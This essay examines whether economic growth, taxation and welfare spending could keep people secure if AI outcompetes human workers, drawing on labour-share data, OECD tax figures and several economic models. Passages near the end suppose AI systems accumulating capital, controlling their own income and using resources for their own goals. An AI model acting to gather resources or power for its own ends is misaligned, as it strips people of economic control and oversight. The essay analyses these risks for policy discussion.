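# Whether growth, taxation and the welfare state can keep people secure if AI outcompetes them economically

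## What would have to be true for people to stay secure

Most households in rich countries live mainly on wages, and their governments pay for pensions, hospitals and unemployment benefits largely by taxing those wages and what households buy with them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could undermine both household incomes and tax revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* defines transformative AI as machines, including robots, that can do essentially all economically valuable work. If such machines also cost less than people, wages might no longer support most households. A common answer is that the economy would by then be rich enough for taxes and transfers (payments from the state to people) to keep everyone secure. Judging that answer takes political history as well as public finance, because governments would have to keep levying the taxes and making the payments.

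To outcompete people, AI has to do the same amount of work, at the same quality, for less money in nearly every task. A translation system that matches a human translator but costs more to run than the translator's fee takes no work from anyone. If it costs a tenth of the fee, it limits what the translator can charge.

A secure person can count on food, housing, heating and medical care, now and in twenty years, without depending on one person's goodwill. An adult who lives on a rich uncle's monthly allowance may eat well and still be insecure, because a quarrel could end it. A pensioner with less money is much more secure if she has a legal right to her pension, a court that will enforce that right, and a vote.

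### The reassuring argument

When a machine replaces a worker, the work still gets done. If the machine does a clerk's job for a tenth of the clerk's salary, the firm saves the other nine tenths, which become higher profits, lower prices or new investment. Mass unemployment would then be a problem of distribution, in a country with more to distribute than any before it. The most confident versions of this argument rest on a scenario Dorrell describes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, with sustained growth of 20 to 30% a year once AI can automate any task, perhaps including the invention of new technology.

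Some arithmetic shows how much growth of that kind would do. Call a country's yearly income Y, its population N, and the cost of one person's basic needs for a year P. A state that takes a share t of all income and hands it out equally gives each person tY/N. This covers basic needs if tY/N is at least P, so the smallest sufficient share is

t = NP / Y.

US national income is about $33 trillion a year, and the country has roughly 340 million people. If basic needs cost $20,000 per person per year, a figure used purely for illustration, the state would have to take about 21% of national income to cover them for everyone. After ten years of 20% annual growth, income would be 6.2 times larger, and the same payment, in constant prices, would take 3.3% of it. After ten years of 30% growth, the share would be 1.5%. With ordinary growth of 2%, it would still be 17%.

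The starting figure of 21% is about the share of national income that governments in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, already spend on social policy. The argument can therefore start from a burden that rich countries carry today, which growth would then shrink. Owners would also have little reason to resist, because someone who gives up 3% of an income that has grown sixfold is still far better off than before.

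Governments would also have policies to choose from. An Economist column republished by Mint lists higher consumption taxes, taxes on capital, and wider ownership of shares, which many workers already hold through retirement accounts. It concludes that there are "plenty of tools for sharing the prosperity", but leaves open whether politicians would use them. Some people who build AI also support sharing the gains. According to Dorrell, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton have all endorsed a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested a special tax on AI companies.

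### Four conditions

The arithmetic is sound, but it takes a good deal for granted. It assumes that Y grows, that the tax office can reach Y, that P stays put while everything else changes, and that those in charge choose a sufficient t every year, indefinitely. Spelled out, people stay secure if four things are true:

1. Enough income exists, and people can consume it.
2. A state can capture part of that income.
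3. The payments buy what people need.
4. Those with power keep paying.

All four have to hold together. Each also needs a little economic vocabulary.

**Enough income.** Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to owners. Suppose a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity. If $60 goes to the staff, the labour share is 60%, and the other $40 is the capital share, which goes to whoever owns the ovens, the building and the business. If machines replaced the staff, the bakery might make $200, but all of it would go to the owners, and the former staff would have no claim on it. Korinek and Lockwood add that, late in this process, AI systems might absorb a growing part of the economy's resources for purposes that bypass human consumption. Data centres that earn money to build more data centres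 would be an example. National income could then be enormous even if the part that people eat, live in or enjoy was not.

**Capture.** How much capital income a state can tax without discouraging investment depends on how much of it is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to attract the investment. Suppose a baker can leave $50,000 in a fund that pays 5% or spend it on an oven. The baker will buy the oven only if it is expected to bring in at least $2,500 a year after wear and tear, plus something for the risk. That minimum is the normal return, and taxing it means fewer ovens. If the bakery is at the only exit of a busy station and earns an extra $30,000 a year because of its location, that extra is rent. A state could tax most of it away and the bakery would stay open.

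How easily a state could tax AI profits therefore depends heavily on how much of them is rent. But the two kinds of income look alike in the accounts. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a very high profit may be the reward for a risky investment, and that taxing it as rent discourages more such investments.

**What the payments buy.** The payments must cover basic needs, whose cost is P in the formula. If every tenant in a town with a fixed number of flats receives another $500 a month, landlords can take much of it by raising rents. Fast growth leaves room for some price increases. In the example of 20% growth for ten years, a tripling of the cost of basic needs would raise the necessary tax from 3.3% to 10% of national income, still half the initial rate. That cost would have to rise as fast as total income, sixfold in ten years, to wipe out the gain. With slow growth, a small price rise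 would be enough to do so.

**Continued payment.** Leverage is whatever people can withhold or threaten to make the powerful take account of them. When bakers strike, the shop has no bread to sell, so the owner has a reason to settle. Citizens can withhold work, taxes and military service from a government, and can vote against it or revolt. Such leverage already shapes automation. Dorrell recalls that US dockworkers went on strike for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. The ports still needed them, and although they did not get the ban, they won protection against fully automated equipment. The owner of a bakery that runs itself would lose nothing in a walkout, and some writers expect governments that no longer need people's work to lose interest in their welfare. Others expect protection to last, partly because votes depend less directly on employment.

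Growth makes some of these conditions easier to meet and can make others harder. It lowers the share of income that a state must collect to support people generously. But if ownership is highly concentrated, growth also enriches the people who would have to be taxed, and they can spend part of the money on politics.

### Who gets the income now

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. It stayed between roughly 62 and 65% for most of the postwar period up to about 2000 (Los Angeles Times, *Why are workers feeling so stressed?*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series, which covers businesses outside farming, began in 1947 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

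A broader measure, covering the whole economy, has also fallen. *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2%, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

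Some of the decline comes from how income is counted. More US businesses now pass their profits straight to their owners, so the earnings of a partner in a law firm or hedge fund may count as profit even though the partner works for them. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, raises this problem in the Hindustan Times article but still thinks the main cause is that "workers just don't have leverage to bid up their wages". Jason Draho of the bank UBS expects the decline to reach a limit, because a continued sharp fall would make politics "push back". Gould and Draho are already disagreeing, on a small scale, about the fourth condition.

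Labour's share of income has also fallen outside the United States, though the fall looks less dramatic. The economist Brent Neiman, in *Why Labor’s Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, reports that labour shares were also well below their historical values in Germany and Japan, where unions or labour laws were strong, and in China and India. The decline was generally largest where prices of computing and communications equipment had fallen most, so Neiman blames technology more than corporate market power. According to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), labour's share of global income fell from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024. Levels from these different series do not compare well with one another, so the direction of change is more reliable.

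### What states tax and what they spend

Tax revenue in OECD countries averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest on record. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives the sources for 2023, the latest year with complete data:

| Source of tax revenue, 2023 | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% |
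| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The top two rows add up to about half of tax revenue, the share commentators usually attribute to labour. This slightly overstates labour's share, since people also pay personal income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) separated these sources for 29 countries. Wages were the largest source in all of them, and in 15 they supplied between 60 and 80% of personal income tax. If the average country falls in that range, wages directly provide some 40 to 45% of all tax revenue, or about 14% of GDP. Capital income supplied less than 5% of personal income tax in ten countries, and no more than about 18% in any country.

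The indirect dependence is larger. People pay consumption taxes mostly out of wages, or out of pensions and benefits that other people's wages finance. Pensions and benefits are the second-largest source of personal income tax in 11 countries, but some of that revenue is money the state has just paid out. Corporate income tax, which falls directly on profits, raised 3.8% of GDP in 2023, enough to pay for less than a fifth of social spending. It would raise more if income shifted from wages to profits.

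Low- and middle-income countries rely less on taxing wages directly, since taxes on goods and services bring in more than half of their revenue, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. But low-income countries collect only 13% of GDP in total, against 31% in high-income ones. The reassuring argument depends on an effective tax office, and much of the world does not have one that can collect revenue on the scale of high-income countries.

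The OECD's *Social spending* estimates that public social expenditure averaged 20.5% of GDP in 2022, down from a pandemic peak of 23% in 2020. Austria, Finland and France each spent just over 30% in 2024, while Chile, Ireland, Mexico and several others spent 15% or less. Big welfare states are fairly recent. Across 17 countries with long records, the average rose from 7.9% in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000.

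Most social spending already goes to people who are not at work. EU Reporter's *EU social benefits expenditure up 7% in 2024*, which uses a broader European definition, puts old age at 41.5% of benefits and sickness and health care at 29.7%. Optimists can point out that rich countries have supported tens of millions of non-workers for decades, but those non-workers are largely the parents of the workers who pay, or are in a position those workers will later be in themselves. Private social spending, mainly health insurance and pensions, added another 12.8% of GDP in the United States in 2021, against an OECD average of 3.5%. Workers who get this cover through an employer can lose it if they lose their job.

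### Jobs and output in late 2026

AI has not yet produced mass unemployment. The average unemployment rate in the OECD was 4.9% in May 2026. TUAC's *Employment Outlook 2026* (2026), a comment from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, calls this low but notes that rates were edging up in many countries. In the United States the rate was 4.2% in September, when employers added 29,000 jobs, about a third of what forecasters expected, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). Layoffs had hardly changed. Possible explanations for the weak hiring include AI and tougher immigration policy, which has slowed the growth of the workforce.

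Output per hour in US businesses has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. This is a clear improvement but far from explosive growth. AI may also explain little of it, since the gains so far predate AI, according to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

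The first effects of AI may appear in the labour share rather than in unemployment. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests in the Hindustan Times article that AI could already be lowering that share without destroying jobs, by taking over tasks that highly paid people used to do. A computer science graduate, for example, still finds work, but at a lower salary than they hoped. The AI boom also moves profits towards companies that employ few people. Alphabet, Google's parent, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth of the employees.

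Forecasts vary widely, and many fall well short of AI outcompeting people at nearly everything. Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs think that AI could displace 6 to 7% of jobs during its adoption and would also create new ones. Korinek and Lockwood build their analysis on large-scale displacement but say it is not certain, because demand for some human-made goods and services may survive extremely capable machines. Dorrell cites the economist Daniel Susskind, who suggests that people may prefer a human artist, teacher or psychologist, and may feel obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics, whatever the machines can do. Susskind accepts that those preferences could shift as AI improves.

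## What happens to wages and ownership when machines can do the work

A spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive, but a firm that wants more accounts done still has to hire accountants. If a system can do the accounts by itself, the firm can choose to use it instead of hiring. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one raises the other's share of income, and substitutes if it lowers that share. Much of the disagreement about future wages is about whether AI and human work will be complements or substitutes.

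Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build a simple model of the whole economy around this question. Output Y requires physical capital K and a cognitive input S, the instructions that tell the capital what to do:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI).

K includes every machine that does something physical, from lorries to robots, as well as the chips in data centres. H is human cognitive work and AI is the work of software. A lorry needs a driver, human or artificial, and a driver without a lorry delivers nothing, so K and S are always complements. H and AI may be either. One way to write their combination is

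S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω).

Here β is the weight of human work, and ω, which can be at most 1, measures how easily AI replaces it. Below zero the two are complements, and above zero they are substitutes. If each input earns what it adds to output, it follows that

AI's income / human income = [(1 − β)/β] × (AI/H)^ω.

Suppose the weights are equal and the amount of AI grows to 100 times that of human work. With ω = −1, AI earns one cent for every dollar people earn, because human work has become the scarce input. With ω = 0.5, AI earns ten dollars for every dollar people earn.

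In the first of the model's three main cases, AI remains a tool and ω stays below zero. The human share of income settles well above zero, however much AI there is.

In the second case, AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others. Suppose a house takes 100 days of work, and machines take over 90 of them at almost no cost. A builder who wants to build more houses still needs people for the other ten days, and their pay now makes up nearly the whole cost of the work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts towards the tasks where productivity has stopped rising. The human share therefore recovers in the long run, although Growiec and colleagues expect AI's share and inequality to rise first, possibly for a long time.

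In the third case, machines can also do the last ten days. People are no longer essential to any task, AI grows without limit relative to human work, and the human share of income tends to zero. The share going to AI software also tends to zero, after a possible boom. Software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners end up with nearly all the income. A company with exclusive control of the best software might keep more of it, but the model does not resolve the effect of market power.

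### A falling share and a falling wage

A labour share close to zero does not by itself make workers poor, because total wages are the labour share multiplied by output. Total wages fall only if the share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000. If the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, total wages fall from 60 to 50, so workers as a group lose a sixth of their income, while owners' income rises from 40 to 950. If the share falls only to 10%, total wages rise to 100. At a share of 6%, total wages stay at 60.

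The total can also hide large differences between workers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, group workers by how AI affects their jobs. Translators, routine coders and customer service staff compete with AI, and their pay falls in absolute terms while output rises. The model assumes AI cannot replace doctors and teachers, and their pay rises in line with output. The engineers who build AI do even better. During the transition, the pay gap between these engineers and the workers who compete with AI depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining translators as engineers would therefore help those who retrain but not narrow the gap for the rest.

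### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate several paths to full automation. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task a person can. They divide human work into tiny tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. As computers improve, machines can perform more of the tasks in the ranking, and only people can do the rest.

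Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation pushes people out of some tasks and crowds them into the others, while investment adds machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the model, labour stays scarce as long as the share of tasks that only people can do exceeds people's share of the combined workforce of people and machines. If there are nine machines for every person, each able to do one person's work, people make up 10% of that workforce and stay scarce until machines can do 90% of the tasks. Beyond that point, some tasks still need people, but there are more people than those tasks require. The surplus workers compete directly with machines and, because all workers are interchangeable in the model, everyone's wage collapses to what a machine earns.

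The simulations start with a labour share of 66% and with machines already doing about 61% of tasks.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
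| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The parameter values imply that the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after the collapse, while output in the baseline AGI scenario ends up growing 18% a year. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They also come from a version of the model in which automation is the only technological change. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research too, wages eventually rise again, although the labour share keeps falling. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, holds wages back, so that they peak after about ten years even with business as usual.

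### A ceiling and a floor for wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a conclusion that looks much more cheerful. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an Anthropic advisory council, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Growth cannot continue without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. Supplementary work, possibly including hospitality and the arts, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Once AI can do all work and computing power keeps expanding, the economy automates all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside machines.

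From then on, wages have a ceiling. Suppose the computing power needed to replace an accountant could earn $40,000 a year in some other use. An accountant who asks for more than $40,000 loses the job to a machine. People in supplementary jobs that machines could do but that aren't worth automating earn less than it would cost to replace them. As the economy builds more data centres, output keeps growing but the ceiling does not rise, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If AI also speeds up science, the ceiling can rise, but more slowly than output.

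This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers combined. Even with the lowest figure for the brain, computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold, or double about 16 times, to match eight billion brains.

One encouraging result is a proof that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as before, they would produce what they used to. If they were earning less than that outside the zone, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. Total wages outside must therefore be at least as high as before.

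Korinek and Suh's simulation, in which wages fall by nearly two thirds, is consistent with Restrepo's proof because the two start from different economies. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI has no computing power or other machines, so people can move into the zone with everything they need. In the simulation, people start with machines that make their scarce labour more valuable than it would be alone. Automation removes this premium, and the wage falls to what a person can produce unaided. Wages therefore have a floor, but it could be very low. A nurse in the zone would need a hospital, and a farmer would need a tractor and land. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources. Even where the proof holds, it covers only total wages, so some workers can lose badly. If the speed of automation depends on better algorithms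 rather than more computers, he expects sudden pay cuts for some workers and large temporary premiums for others.

### Comparative advantage and the working horse

A common reply to such worries is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. One producer has a comparative advantage over another in a task if it gives up less other work to do that task. This can be true even of a producer that is worse at everything. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple example to show why that advantage did not save working horses.

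A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre takes the time the horse would need to haul 5 ton-miles, or the tractor 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with both should let the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles bring in $1 and the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

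A farmer can use comparative advantage to choose a job for a horse, but it doesn't show whether the work will earn enough to pay for the horse's feed. The same is true of people. Joel Mokyr and two fellow economists wrote in 2015 that comparative advantage suggests most workers will still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy. They may be right, but those tasks could pay too little to live on.

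Horses remained useful through a good deal of earlier technological change. Railways destroyed long-distance coach services, but goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then an engine arrived that could replace horses in nearly everything. A passage reproduced on The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* puts the number of working horses in England at 3.25 million in 1901 and below 2 million in 1924. By 1960, the horse population of the United States was 85% below its peak.

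The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not keep horses in work. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that horses and mules ate the output of about 27% of the cropland Americans harvested between 1880 and 1920. In the discussion below *Learning more from horse employment history*, its author accepts that the analogy with people has a weakness here. Tractors did not make stables, vets or the farmer's time cheaper, whereas AI could lower the cost of much more of what people need.

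Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same argument about people with a standard formula. Let L be the number of workers, K the capital they work with and A the level of technology. If output is AL^aK^b, the wage is

aAL^(a−1)K^b.

AI that fully substitutes for people adds to L. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a tenfold increase in L cuts the wage by 60% if nothing else changes. A tenfold increase in K would cancel the loss, and better technology could more than cancel it. Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years, but expects innovation to slow eventually while land and energy remain scarce. In an economy of people alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labour would become scarce again. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so competition with them could hold wages below human subsistence.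 Barnett guesses that the chance of this is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

### Who owns the machines

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines, so falling wages matter much less to someone with enough capital. But most people own very little capital.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulation by the rich has tended to limit itself. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and carpenters' wages rise. But if robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding both, and this limit disappears.

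Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and automation adds little to the value of an ordinary house. Company shares should gain much more. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%, so the Gini coefficient for these shares is at least roughly 0.9. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated.

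If machines did the work, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Different saving rates would push inequality higher. Suppose two families with equal fortunes earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its return. After 50 years the first family is about ten times as rich as the second. Someone with neither capital nor a decent wage could not start to save. Poor countries would face a similar problem, since they have mostly caught up with rich ones by putting cheap labour to better use.

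The argument assumes that machines are close substitutes for people across the economy, that governments do little to redistribute, and that heirs don't squander their fortunes, as they often have. Trammell and Patel think family trusts and AI could make fortunes last longer, which is quite speculative. They also think a high, progressive tax on capital could stop the spiral, if countries can coordinate on it.

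Another assumption is that people will keep owning the machines. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in a comment below the essay that AI systems are more likely to end up with the capital. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and AI systems would understand these better than human investors, so the human share of capital could fall to roughly nothing. Growiec and colleagues include a version of this in which autonomous AI controls the income it earns and accumulates its own machines. Inequality among people might then even decline while people as a group own less and less of the economy, a change that a Gini coefficient counting only people would not show.

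Another objection is that inequality can exist without poverty. If everyone can afford food, housing and medical care, a Gini coefficient of 0.95 may be bad for politics without leaving anyone poor. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high after full automation. Their argument is about who would own the economy, and therefore who would have to agree to share it.

### Work that machines cannot take over

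The bleakest results require machines to replace people in essentially every task that matters. If some essential tasks remain hard to automate, the economy stays in the second of Growiec and colleagues' cases, and the people who can do those tasks could become very well paid. Growiec and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Jones (2026), who calls such tasks weak links. Trammell and Patel agree with the logic and say the labour share could even rise if human labour remains a bottleneck.

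Past experience favours this view. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that, at least in the United States, capital has not been a close substitute for labour. But those studies end in 2017 and cover machines that needed people to run them, so they provide little evidence about machines that do not.

Wages also depend on the pace of automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. A few tasks that still need people are therefore not enough to keep wages up if machines take over the others quickly, because everyone who loses a job competes for the same remaining work. That competition would be fiercer if many people could do the remaining tasks, as might be true of cleaning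 or care work. If the tasks required rare skills, a small group could become rich while most people's wages collapsed.

The preference for human workers that Susskind describes could also support wages. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. A government could also protect human work by law. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts to hold back automation after year 14, and wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

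Voluntary demand for human work would avoid that cost, but Restrepo doubts that it would lift wages above the ceiling he expects AI to set. He suggests that an artificial therapist that knew a patient perfectly and was available day and night might make up for the lack of a human touch, as might a medical system that could save a sick child. These examples support his view because patients mostly want to get better. His argument is less convincing for a football match, a wedding or a friend's concert, where the presence of particular people is much of what the audience wants. Computing power cannot replace that, so his ceiling on wages would not apply.

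In the earlier example, total wages fell from 60 to 50 as output rose to 1,000. If 6% of all spending went to human work, wages would return to 60, and 20% would raise them to 200. That seems possible in a rich economy where little else is scarce. However, Trammell and Patel point out that having some human jobs left is not enough, because people must also shift their spending towards human work as machine-made alternatives become plentiful. If ownership is as concentrated as Trammell and Patel expect, most of the customers who can pay for a human waiter, teacher or musician will be the people who own the machines.

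## Where a state can find revenue when wages shrink

If most income goes to the owners of machines, a state that wants to support everyone else has to tax the machines, their owners or consumption. Rich countries are not set up for this because much of their revenue still comes from wages. Raising the tax rate on wages would help for a while, but the most revenue it can bring in falls as wages become a smaller part of the economy.

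### The most that wage taxes can raise

Korinek and Lockwood derive this limit from a standard model of production. Let a be the capital share of income, so the labour share is 1 − a. Let τ be the tax rate on wages and e be a measure of how strongly people respond to it. If e = 0.5, a tax that cuts take-home pay by 10% makes people work about 5% less.

A higher rate collects more from each dollar of wages, but people work less and output falls. Output falls by a smaller percentage than work does, because the machines keep running. Revenue is therefore proportional to

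τ(1 − τ)^(e(1 − a)),

which is highest when τ = 1/(1 + e(1 − a)). At that rate, the tax brings in this share of output:

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a)).

With e = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |

No government would want to tax wages at these rates. At a capital share of 40%, the 77% tax would make output about 36% lower than with no wage tax, even if the number of machines stayed the same. But the table shows that once the capital share reaches 80%, no wage tax rate could cover social spending at the OECD average of 20.5% of GDP.

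These are shares of output, and output may be growing. In the earlier example, output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. The most a wage tax can raise then rises from 46 to 49, so the state could in principle spend as much as before. To do so, it would have to take 98% of workers' earnings, while the owners paid nothing on an income of 950.

### Growth with a larger deficit

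Public budgets could come under pressure long before wages become unimportant. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where the effective tax rate is 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income, so the state loses €17.40 when €100 moves from wages to profits.

In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private economy and another 2.5% in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by 12%. Tax revenue grows more slowly, and people, now richer, want more health care and education. If the government meets that demand, its annual deficit rises by 0.87% of output. If it freezes services, the deficit falls by 1.54% of output. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

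This is a modest amount of automation, and everyone in the model still has a job, so it leaves out the cost of supporting the unemployed. Pensions and other cash benefits in the model also grow as fast as the economy. A government that tied them to prices instead could save enough to cover the gap, but pensioners would receive less.

Most of the damage comes from the difference between the two tax rates, which a government could reduce. The difference is also large in the United States, where the rates are about 25% for labour and 5% for equipment and software, according to an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that Michel cites in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* finds that, of the cases it considers, US federal debt falls furthest when workers lose their jobs to AI and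 the gains go to people at the top. Even then, taxes reach only a fraction of the new capital income. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its current share of GDP.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood mainly propose a consumption tax for as long as people still consume most of what the economy makes. Such a tax also falls on wealth, although it sounds like a tax on the poor, who spend nearly everything they have.

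Suppose a retired couple have $100,000 in the bank when the government introduces a 25% consumption tax. Goods that cost $100 now cost $125, so the couple's savings buy what $80,000 would have bought before. The state has in effect taken a fifth of their savings, and a fifth of every future wage, since $1,000 of pay now buys what $800 did. In general, a consumption tax at a constant rate c has the same effect as a tax of c/(1 + c) on wages plus a one-time levy of the same fraction on the wealth people hold when the tax begins.

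The couple cannot avoid the consumption tax by waiting to spend, but it does not reduce their reward for saving. If their savings earn 5%, they will have $105,000 in a year, which will buy what $84,000 buys without the tax. That is 5% more than they could buy today, the same gain as without the tax. A 20% tax on the return itself would cost them nothing if they spent all their money at once, but it would lower their return from 5% to 4%, and after 30 years they could buy 25% less than without it. Such a tax discourages saving and the investment in new machines that saving funds. Korinek and Lockwood prove that in their model a government could replace any tax on normal returns with a higher consumption tax and make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

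The levy on existing wealth works because people do not expect it. If they expect the consumption tax to rise next year, they will buy things this year instead. A government could also tax wealth openly, once, at the same rate. But savers would have good reason to fear that the government would do it again, and Korinek and Lockwood set the idea aside as impractical.

In an economy without wages, a consumption tax could in theory be very high. Consider a case with two people, where one owns everything, the other owns nothing, and the economy makes $100 of consumer goods a day. The state taxes consumption and splits the revenue equally between them. At a rate of 100%, the person without property can buy $25 of goods at pre-tax prices. At 900%, that rises to $45, and at still higher rates both people approach $50. The owner still gets the full reward for saving, and the tax can't discourage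 work because nobody is working.

Actual governments would run into trouble much sooner. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax replacing all other US taxes, which raise about 25% of GDP, would need a rate of 37.5%, because consumption is about two-thirds of income. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to a third of income, raising the same revenue would require a rate of 75%, and if it fell to a tenth, 250%.

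High tax rates encourage evasion and black markets, and they push people into doing things for themselves. A consumption tax makes a dishwasher more expensive, but no state can tax the half hour someone spends washing dishes by hand. The economic loss from such distortions rises roughly with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the loss. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could reduce the problem by taxing goods used in time-consuming activities at higher rates. In the dishwasher example, this would mean a higher tax on washing-up liquid.

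Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is not convinced that such refinements would be worth the trouble, and thinks the change would be less drastic than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax (VAT), a consumption tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. Even the US income tax works much like a consumption tax for most households, because it exempts many forms of saving. And if AI makes everyone much richer, fairly low rates should be enough. This last point holds only if consumption grows along with output.

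If evasion or administrative problems limit how high the consumption tax can go, Korinek and Lockwood would tax normal returns after all. Introducing a small tax on these returns does very little harm to investment, and redistributing the revenue helps poorer people immediately.

### Harvesting from AI that people do not own or enjoy

A consumption tax raises no revenue from output that nobody consumes. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later economy in which AI systems use most resources for their own purposes, or in which a few owners already have everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income. The state would then have to tax capital directly and decide how much to take each year, since the more it takes, the more slowly capital grows.

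In the model, a single AI entity owns all the capital, K. Each year K becomes AK, which includes new output and the capital that has not worn out. The AI spends part of this on its own goals. The state takes a share h of the remainder and gives it to people, and the rest becomes next year's capital. Raising h gives people more now but slows the growth of the capital that funds later transfers. After t years, human consumption is proportional to h(1 − h)^t.

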